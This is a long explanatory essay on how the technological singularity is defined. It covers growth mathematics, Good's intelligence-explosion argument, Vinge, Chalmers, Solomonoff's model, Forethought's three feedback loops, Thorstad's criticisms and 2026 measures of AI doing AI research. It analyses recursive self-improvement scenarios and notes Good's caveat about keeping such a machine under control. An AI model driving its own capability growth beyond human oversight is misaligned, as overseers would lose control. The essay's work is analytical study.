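# How thinkers define the singularity: as a change in technology, the economy, biology or society

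## What does "singularity" mean, and why are there several definitions?

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted break in history after which human affairs no longer follow their earlier pattern. Many versions place the break in this century and give artificial intelligence a large part in it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word into use with a 1983 magazine article about intelligences greater than our own. The inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced it to a much wider public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but by then he meant something different by it. Other writers apply the word to a jump in economic growth, the merging of people with computers, or a new organisation of society.

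The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite, well-defined value. For example, the function 1/x has one at x = 0. Some growth curves have one at a specific date, and the metaphor started with those curves.

### Growth that becomes infinite at a date

A single equation covers the main cases:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is whatever grows, for instance the stock of technological knowledge, and X′ is the amount added per year. The constant g sets the pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing stock helps to produce more of it. The economists Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, give the exact solution for a starting value X₀:

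X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ)) if φ ≠ 1, and X(t) = X₀e^(gt) if φ = 1.

Take X₀ = 1 and g = 0.02, so that X starts out growing at 2% a year whatever φ is.

When φ = 1, the growth rate stays at 2% forever, so X grows exponentially. It doubles about every 35 years and reaches about 485 million after a thousand years, but it never becomes infinite.

When φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with size, which makes the growth hyperbolic. At φ = 2, the rate is 2% when X is 1, 4% when X is 2 and 8% when X is 4. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years, and X becomes infinite in year 50, which is the curve's finite-time singularity. In general, the singularity falls in year X₀^(1−φ) / ((φ−1)g), which is year 100 for φ = 1.5.

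With φ below 1, X still grows without limit, but the percentage rate sinks towards zero.

| φ | X in year 25 | X in year 49 | X in year 99 | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.22 | 3.96 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.66 | 7.24 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.84 | 10,000 | year 100 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 50 | – | year 50 |

After 25 years, the highest of these curves is less than 30% above the lowest, so it would be hard to tell from noisy data which curve is the right one. Yet one of them reaches infinity within another 25 years, and two never do. The date at which a curve reaches infinity is also very sensitive to the exponent, moving to year 500 at φ = 1.1 and year 5,000 at φ = 1.01.

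Accelerating growth does not by itself imply a finite-time singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several intermediate cases. In one family, taken from the roboticist Hans Moravec, growth is only slightly faster than proportional to X. If X′ = (1 + log X)X, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential. The growth rate rises exponentially, but X is still finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution becomes exp(tan t), which is infinite at t = π/2. Whether the model has a singularity therefore depends on a modest change in an assumption that nobody can measure directly.

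### Why the infinity belongs to the model

The economist Robert Solow rejected φ > 1 outright because it implies infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Hakenes and Irmen extend his test to the past by requiring that knowledge reach zero only in the infinitely distant past. This rules out every exponent below 1 as well. With φ = 0.5 and the numbers above, for example, knowledge is exactly zero a hundred years before the starting date. Only φ = 1 passes both tests, and there is no particular reason why the real exponent should be exactly 1.

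It is doubtful that this proves knowledge grows exponentially, though it may look that way to an economist. Sandberg questions why a highly simplified model should have to hold for all time.

A model can fit the past and the near future well but stop applying later. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain points where quantities become infinite, and physicists treat those points as limits of the theories. Sandberg also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that mathematical singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

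Physics also limits growth, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume of space that a civilisation can reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, so any growth that needs matter or room must eventually slow to a polynomial rate. This rules out endless exponential growth as well as hyperbolic growth, yet economists still use exponentials for the next few decades. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sensibly distinguishes infinite output in finite time, which is impossible, from a large acceleration in economic growth, which advanced AI could still cause.

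In the example with φ = 2, the equation must therefore stop describing X at some time before year 50. What follows could be a slowdown, a collapse, or a new kind of growth under other rules, and the equation gives no information about which. Sandberg complains that many people dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume a technological singularity has to be a mathematical one.

### One sentence about von Neumann

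The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to human history in an obituary for his friend John von Neumann, who had worked on subjects from quantum theory to the first electronic computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology "and changes in the mode of human life". These made it seem that humanity was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

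Ulam gives no date or mechanism, does not mention intelligent machines, and leaves open which of the two men used the word. When he sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, he explained that he had written it in haste for a deadline. The draft, which survives with the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), already has the sentence in its final wording. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, finite or infinite. Ulam may have had that meaning in mind, or he may have used "essential" only to mean "fundamental".

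The sentence links technology with the mode of human life, so later writers could give it a technological or a social reading. The context slightly favours the social reading, because just before it Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and its present scientific curiosity cease. Yet the technological reading has become the usual one. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, a popular collection by the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2012), replaces Ulam's words about the mode of human life with an ellipsis.

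Intelligent machines entered through another door. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion" once one exists. Vinge later attached the word "singularity" to the arrival of such minds. Two terms from this line of thought recur throughout the literature:

- *Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of 1997, which Danaylov reprints, requires it to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", scientific creativity and social skills included. It may be a computer, a network or living tissue, and it need not be conscious.
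- *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which a system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system does the next round better. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the usual case, in which people design an AI that can improve its own design and further improvements then follow at an accelerating rate.

The philosopher David Chalmers built his definition from these two parts. In *The Singularity* (2010), he takes the core sense of the word to be Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything diverges to infinity. In his reply to 26 commentaries on that paper, he reduced the definition to a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. By this definition, Ulam's sentence describes a singularity only if one adds intelligent machines to it.

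### Sandberg's nine meanings

By 2010 the word had so many meanings that Sandberg made a list. The table gives the nine meanings he listed, each with one of the proponents he names.

| Meaning | What the singularity is | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change alongside | Ray Kurzweil |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology that speeds up the development of further technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
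| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems that improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The creation of minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute, a research group on AI |
| Prediction horizon | The point beyond which present people cannot foresee events | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin, cyberneticist |
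| Complexity disaster | A crisis in a system whose growing connections bring both gains and instability | Didier Sornette, physicist |
| Inflexion point | The moment on an S-shaped growth curve when acceleration turns into slowdown | Theodore Modis, forecaster |
| Infinite progress | A rate of progress that becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

The last row is the sense closest to the word's origin in mathematics, but Sandberg remarks that few if any writers find literally infinite progress plausible. The one possible exception he can think of is the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite state of information at the end of a collapsing universe, though nobody inside that universe would experience reaching the end. Refuting this sense does not refute the other eight.

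Some of the eight definitions hardly resemble each other. One is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where yearly growth peaks and is about to fall, which is nearly the opposite of another, a curve that rises to infinity. Superintelligence could also emerge without any acceleration. In Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, which he takes from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, machine ability rises in a straight line past a fixed human level. Suppose people score between 90 and 110 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain 2 points a year. For 45 years, every machine scores below every person. Machines then cross the entire human range in ten years, which would feel to onlookers like a sudden leap, though the pace never changed.

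Under any of these definitions, a singularity may be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. It may also unfold on the timescale of computers, human lives or historical eras. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011), a shorter version of the survey, keeps the nine meanings and repeats Sandberg's main complaint that writers conflate things that are likely to happen in parallel but do not have to.

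### Three schools, and where they collide

People had noticed the confusion much earlier. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to start a critical debate by asking 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept alone. Thirteen did (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*), and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list. The attempt only partly worked. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his answer, Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, and that many preferred to discuss their own concept instead.

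In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his point to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

In his comment, Bostrom distinguished between extremely fast technological development, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He asked whether, if the first two happened without the third, there would have been no singularity, or there would have been one and Vinge would have been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not misunderstand each other. Sandberg credits him with being the first to see the three major groupings.

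In the best-known version of the same division, Yudkowsky describes three schools of thought and gives each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. His essay appeared in 2007 on the blog of the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The core claim of *Accelerating Change* is that technology helps to produce more technology, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to date new inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil as an advocate.

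The Event Horizon view holds that technology will soon improve on human brains, which have produced all social and technological progress for about a hundred thousand years, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything in the past. The strong form adds that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting a smarter mind would require being equally smart. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. He names Vinge as the view's advocate.

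The core claim of the *intelligence explosion* view is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn raise intelligence, creating a positive feedback cycle. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Intelligence would then surge to a superhuman level before meeting physical limits. Yudkowsky places Good and himself in this group.

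The core claims are compatible, but the strong claims conflict. According to the core claims, faster technology brings smarter minds sooner, those minds speed technology up further, and the outcome looks strange from here. The conflict appears when a forecaster extends today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict a figure for 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can foresee the future after that point. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because the trend comes from decades in which human engineers did the research, and the pace should change once much faster minds take over. The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not work this out, because the claim that intelligence will surge until it nears physical limits is itself a prediction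 about a supposedly unforeseeable future.

The two views conflict only over forecasts for the time after superhuman minds arrive. One can extrapolate a curve up to their arrival and still hold that what follows is unpredictable, and Vinge combined the two in 1993 when he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The conflict is also smaller under Vinge's 1998 wording, since "less understandable" is much weaker than "absolutely unpredictable". The chess example supports only the weaker wording, because someone who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that it will beat him.

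The three schools do not cover every definition either. Yudkowsky deliberately left out the inflexion point because he wanted arguments with premises and conclusions, and he thought "the moment of fastest development" was merely a definition from which nothing followed. Danaylov disagrees with how Vinge is classified, since he thinks Vinge belongs just as much to the Intelligence Explosion school. The historical study *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) also lists three leading theories, but it omits accelerating change and includes the merger of human biology with machine intelligence, alongside the intelligence explosion and the event horizon that such developments create.

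### What is it that breaks?

Some specialists have reacted by avoiding the word. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) begin their chapter on the intelligence explosion by setting out the claims about a singularity that they will not defend. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the word. The introductory site AISafety.info reports that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much, and has separate entries for the intelligence explosion and the "takeoff", the transition to superintelligence. Avoiding the word is good practice for anyone who wants to argue about one mechanism, but it is less help to newspaper readers, who may meet the word in any of its nine meanings.

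It is more useful to sort the definitions by what changes abruptly: the human lead in intelligence, the pace of technology, the human body, the growth of the economy or the organisation of society. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) separates definitions about technology and its effect on human biology from those about economics or sociology. It also presents the singularity as a continuation of a rise in complexity that began with evolution. This is compatible with an abrupt change, because a steady trend in one quantity can produce a sharp break in another. For example, computing power could keep doubling on schedule through the year in which machines begin to outperform their designers.

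Most writers define the singularity as a change in more than one area. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve human beings, through intimate links with computers or biological improvement of the brain. The futurist Michael Anissimov defined the singularity more narrowly, excluding life extension and all biotechnology in a passage that Danaylov reprints. Kurzweil's definition, in the same collection, starts with the pace of technological change and goes on to include business models and the cycle of human life and death.

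## Is it the arrival of machines that improve themselves?

For Good, Vinge and Chalmers, the singularity is the end of the human lead in intelligence. People have designed every machine so far, including every AI, but with recursive self-improvement, machines would do that work themselves. Muehlhauser and Salamon define the singularity as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

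### Good's argument, step by step

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". By 1959 Good had supplied a mechanism: a good enough machine can design a better one. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes both passages. The famous version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. It has four steps:

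1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The weak point is "even better" in the third step. The first two steps show only that the machine would design better machines than people can, but an explosion requires machines to design machines better than themselves, many times over. If the first ultraintelligent machine could at best produce its own equal, both premises would still be true and there would be no explosion.

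*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by nine economists, also disputes that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It argues that even after machines have taken over all AI research, the explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or a shortage of some input limits self-improvement.

Good also asks for more than he needs. A machine that beat everyone at designing AI could start the loop even if it were hopeless at law or poetry. The 1959 version requires only a machine good enough to do the designing.

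Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sandberg leaves out that condition when he quotes the passage. Good also thought someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that isn't evidence about whether the loop of self-improvement would work.

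### Vinge's cause and Vinge's result

In his 1983 article, Vinge predicted that people would create intelligences greater than their own and that, as a result, the world would pass beyond human understanding, through a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Later writers often define the singularity by only the cause or only the result.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) attributes the singularity to superhuman intelligence, which might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, through very close links between people and machines, or through biology. Judging mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware, he writes that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

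Vinge's mechanism is faster trial and error. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them in the real world. People can imagine an action and its consequences, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would have a similar advantage over people, and could use it to create an even more intelligent mind. Sandberg considers this a restatement of Good's intelligence explosion. He also points out that Vinge offers no equations, which leaves open whether progress becomes infinite at some date or only accelerates.

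The result is the prediction horizon, which Vinge knew from writing science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to extrapolate technology realistically. They could once place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was close.

Vinge considers superhuman intelligence more essential to the singularity than the change it causes, writing that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He therefore thinks von Neumann, in the conversation that Ulam recorded, was still talking about normal progress. Vinge expects progress without superhuman minds to bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

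He even describes a future without the singularity. Engineers cannot automate increasingly complex hardware design, so performance levels off in the early 2000s. The computers are very powerful, but none ever "wakes up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) still considered the essential change to be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

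A prediction horizon can arise without a superhuman mind. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price and quantity of a product in turn. For some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic, so a tiny uncertainty about today's market grows exponentially and makes forecasts worthless after a certain number of rounds. Anyone who defines the singularity purely by unpredictability would have to count this market as one, even though the model includes no superhuman mind.

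How much we can predict also depends on the question. For example, Deep Blue's victory at chess is easier to foresee than its moves. In an interview with the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons, Vinge said only that the aftermath is "probably" unknown from our perspective, and that the singularity may not happen.

For anyone who wants evidence, it is better to define the singularity by its cause, the arrival of machines that improve themselves, than as the point where people can no longer foresee the future. Researchers can test whether a machine designs better AI than people do, but it is hard to think of a test that would show that foresight has ended.

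### Solomonoff's equations

Eight years before Vinge's paper, the feedback loop already had a mathematical model. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, attached it to a list of milestones for AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts the clock when a machine near human level exists and people can begin to add copies of it to the computer science community. The model has two equations:

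C′ = Rx

(log x)′ = AC

The symbols have these meanings, with time in years and a prime for the yearly rate of change:

- C is the effective size of the computer science community, people and machines together. The human community alone counts as 1, so C = 1 at the start.
- x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
- R is the rate of spending on AI hardware. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
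- A is the speed at which a community of size 1 improves computing power per dollar. Solomonoff assumes a doubling every four years, which makes A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.1733.

The first equation means that money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, twice as many researchers make computing get cheaper twice as fast. Since x′ = ACx and C′ = Rx, x′ equals (A/R)CC′, which integrates to x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation leaves C alone:

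C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

For large C, the yearly growth is proportional to C². This is the hyperbolic case with an exponent of 2, so C becomes infinite at a finite date whenever R is above zero. Solomonoff gave three dates, which Sandberg repeats. They are slightly too late, as exact integration shows:

| R | Solomonoff's figure | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
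| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

A hundredfold increase in spending shortens the wait by less than a factor of five, because most of the growth comes from the loop.

To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough for a whole community, would then cost 100 billion dollars, falling to about 100 million by 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on gives R = 0.1 and puts the infinity at around 2036. This assumes that someone finds a general theory of problem solving in the meantime, which he thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

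Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and he claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. But even that claim depends on the equations holding almost until the infinity. With R = 0.1, C takes 5.3 years to reach 2 and 9.8 years to reach 10, and it reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity. At that point, the price of computing would be halving every fifteen days, a pace no chip factory could match.

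The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements as the easy ones run out, and the delay between a discovery and its use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both in a newer model, along with the gain in research productivity from better AI. In that model, the delay is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research.

A fixed delay, however short, removes the infinity. If each round of research can use only the computers that existed a month earlier, it starts and ends with a finite amount of computing power, so C is finite at every date. C could still grow enormously, but the delays would have to shrink towards zero for it to become infinite at any date.

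### Chalmers and the extendible method

In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that each step could be examined separately. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as a human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. "Before long" may mean centuries and "soon after" may mean decades, so his singularity could be much slower than Vinge's. He also qualifies each premise with an exception for what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

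The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers requires an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust the process to get a superhuman child. Copying a human brain in detail into a computer might not be extendible either, because engineers could do it without understanding how the brain thinks, although they could run the copy faster. Programming and machine learning look more extendible.

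Present systems support Chalmers on this point so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that a broad index of AI capabilities has risen by a nearly constant amount each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor, across many orders of magnitude. The same method with more computing power gives a better system. The premise requires this to continue well past human level, and a trend from below that level cannot show whether it will.

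The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on a proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This fills the gap in Good's third step, but it is a strong assumption. Suppose the first improvement is 10% and each improvement leads to another only half as large, so that the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then levels off at about 21% above where it began, however many generations follow. Chalmers accepts that returns could diminish in this way, but replies that among humans, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, while the average person invents nothing comparable.

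### Three feedback loops and the returns they need

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to estimate what Chalmers treated as a philosophical assumption. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories and mines needed to make them.

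Each loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. For software, the output is efficiency, meaning how much AI a given stock of chips can support. The central estimate is that doubling the research effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research as the last. But once AI does the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, who finish 1.78 times the work in 89% of the time. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 89% as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into about nine years.

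The range around that estimate is 0.4 to 3.6. At 3.6, the same calculation gives two and a half years. At 0.4, the second doubling takes almost three years and the third takes eight, so progress gradually stalls.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main delay | About 3 months to train a new model | Many months to refit factories and print chips | Years to build factories |
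| Doublings of output per doubling of input | 1.2 | About 5, but fewer for cognitive work alone | 1, or more if robots also improve robots |
| Chance that the loop alone can sustain acceleration | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |
| Possible gain before physical limits | 13 factors of ten | 6 more | 5 more, or 14 with the sun's energy from space |

Combining the loops makes acceleration more likely. Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. These estimates are judgements that leave aside regulation, war and other human obstacles. Software is the fastest loop but, on these estimates, also the most likely to be too weak. An explosion in software could be sudden. The loop most likely to work needs new factories, so an explosion that depended on it would give the world much more warning.

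Solomonoff's model is a version of the chip technology loop in which improvements don't get harder. To include rising difficulty, one can change his second equation to (log x)′ = ACx^(−β), where a higher β means that improvements get harder faster. For large C, C′ is then proportional to C^(2/(1+β)), and C still becomes infinite at a finite date as long as β is below 1. Five doublings of output per doubling of input correspond to β = 0.2. If that figure is roughly right, rising difficulty postpones Solomonoff's singularity but doesn't prevent it, and the delays are a more serious problem for his model.

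Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" loosely, for any feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast. This can include a single large jump in speed when AI replaces human researchers, even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, so a forecast can meet Forethought's definition without meeting theirs.

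### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is the most thorough critic of these growth assumptions. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he first argues that the hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence, because sustained accelerating growth is rare and growth that carries machines far beyond human intelligence would be extraordinary. This seems a fair demand on anyone who is sure that a singularity will come. It has less force against Chalmers, who needs acceleration to last only until AI++, and still less against someone who only thinks a singularity has a substantial probability.

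Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are a standard example, because keeping up the usual rate of doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But an eighteenfold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of effort again produced about five doublings of density. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop the loop if chips had been doing the research.

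He also points to bottlenecks. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, so brilliant algorithms may be of little use while researchers wait for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which the costs of two necessary parts of training add up. If each accounts for half the cost and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if AI makes that part free. Growth would then speed up for a time but not explode. The best reply is that researchers with a fixed number of chips might find experiments that need less computing power, or ways round the slow part. The economists review an attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experimental computing power, but it was inconclusive. The bottleneck argument is probably Thorstad's best objection, because a single bottleneck is enough to slow progress even if returns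 are high elsewhere.

Physical limits are less of a threat, because a distant limit leaves room for a very large rise. Forethought estimates thirteen factors of ten of possible improvement, so software alone could produce about four more jumps as large as the one from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3. Half as many factors would still allow two.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the quantities behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has produced roughly linear gains in performance. The capability index also rises by equal steps as compute multiplies. But intelligence has no natural unit, and equal steps on one scale can be exponential growth on another. The loop depends on how much more AI research the better system gets done, and the test that Cunningham and colleagues use gives the same result on either scale. Linear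 gains alone therefore don't refute the idea of such a loop, though they do show how misleading a graph of computing power can be.

Thorstad's argument shows that Good should not have said an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. It does not show that the returns to self-improvement are too low for an explosion, which would have to be measured. Long historical records are of little help because, as Sandberg notes, they can probably neither support nor refute a self-improvement loop that has not started yet.

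### Measuring AI that does AI research

By 2026 AI companies had begun to publish figures about their own research. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index's reliability depends on how well they judge their own work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on its tests of the model published the same month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

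These two findings are compatible, because a company can hand over a large share of its research to AI long before its progress doubles in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% went on as before, research would speed up by only 35%. The real situation is more complicated, since Claude leads some tasks slowly and helps with many that people lead.

Other measures have risen too, though most of them come from the companies or their staff. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

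- Technical workers in one survey thought that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic researchers who used Claude Mythos Preview put the gain at about four times.
- Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
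- At OpenAI, the share of research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

The last figure measures the input to research, not its output, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The upward trend is more believable than any of the individual numbers.

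Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such figures into a test. They ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. The condition is a product of three terms:

return to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Both this efficiency and the research effort behind it have roughly tripled each year, so the first term is about 1. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity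 of AI research by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if they take the reported fourfold productivity gain at face value and assume there was no gain at the start, productivity rises by only 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although it is getting stronger.

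The calculation probably cannot support a firm conclusion, and the economists themselves call its calibration very rough. The 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the return over those nine would already have reached the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because the economists list estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If everything else stays the same, a tenfold gain lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the condition is met, while a 2.5-fold gain raises it to about 18%. The 9% itself is probably too high, because the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated and refers to human tasks, which are only part of research.

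Two of them, writing separately for METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, said they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck. They also avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full recursive self-improvement requires systems that can entirely build their own successors. Recursive self-improvement is already happening if any feedback counts, but the full version Anthropic describes is still some way off. Even a fully automatic loop could in principle run without accelerating.

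Computing power may be the decisive constraint. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues consider a world in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries add nothing to capability until someone builds more computers. Artificial researchers could keep finding better methods, but nobody could use them yet, so the slow loops in hardware would limit the fast software loop.

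The acceleration might also stay narrow. Improvements to an algorithm are often easy to check, because you can measure whether the new version runs faster, and AI tends to do well at tasks with results that are easy to check. AI research, mathematics and programming could therefore speed up sharply while medicine, management and most of the economy lag behind. A system that did this would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, since people would still surpass it at many intellectual activities, but the cycle of self-improvement he described would be under way.

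## Is it technology as a whole speeding up?

Good and Vinge expected a single invention, the first machine smarter than people, to cause the singularity. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, traces it to an acceleration that began with the first living cells. He defines the singularity as the stage when technology changes so fast that the change amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He treats self-improving AI as one of several products of this acceleration.

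### The law of accelerating returns

The law starts from the claim that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. Kurzweil (2020) gives the example of computer design in *celebrating*, a set of essays reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. They now design chips at workstations, where software works out many of the details. Improvements also multiply each other, so a chip with twice as many components, each running twice as fast, does four times the work.

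Investment creates a second feedback loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, more money goes into making and improving computers, so the growth rate itself increases. In Kurzweil's data, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

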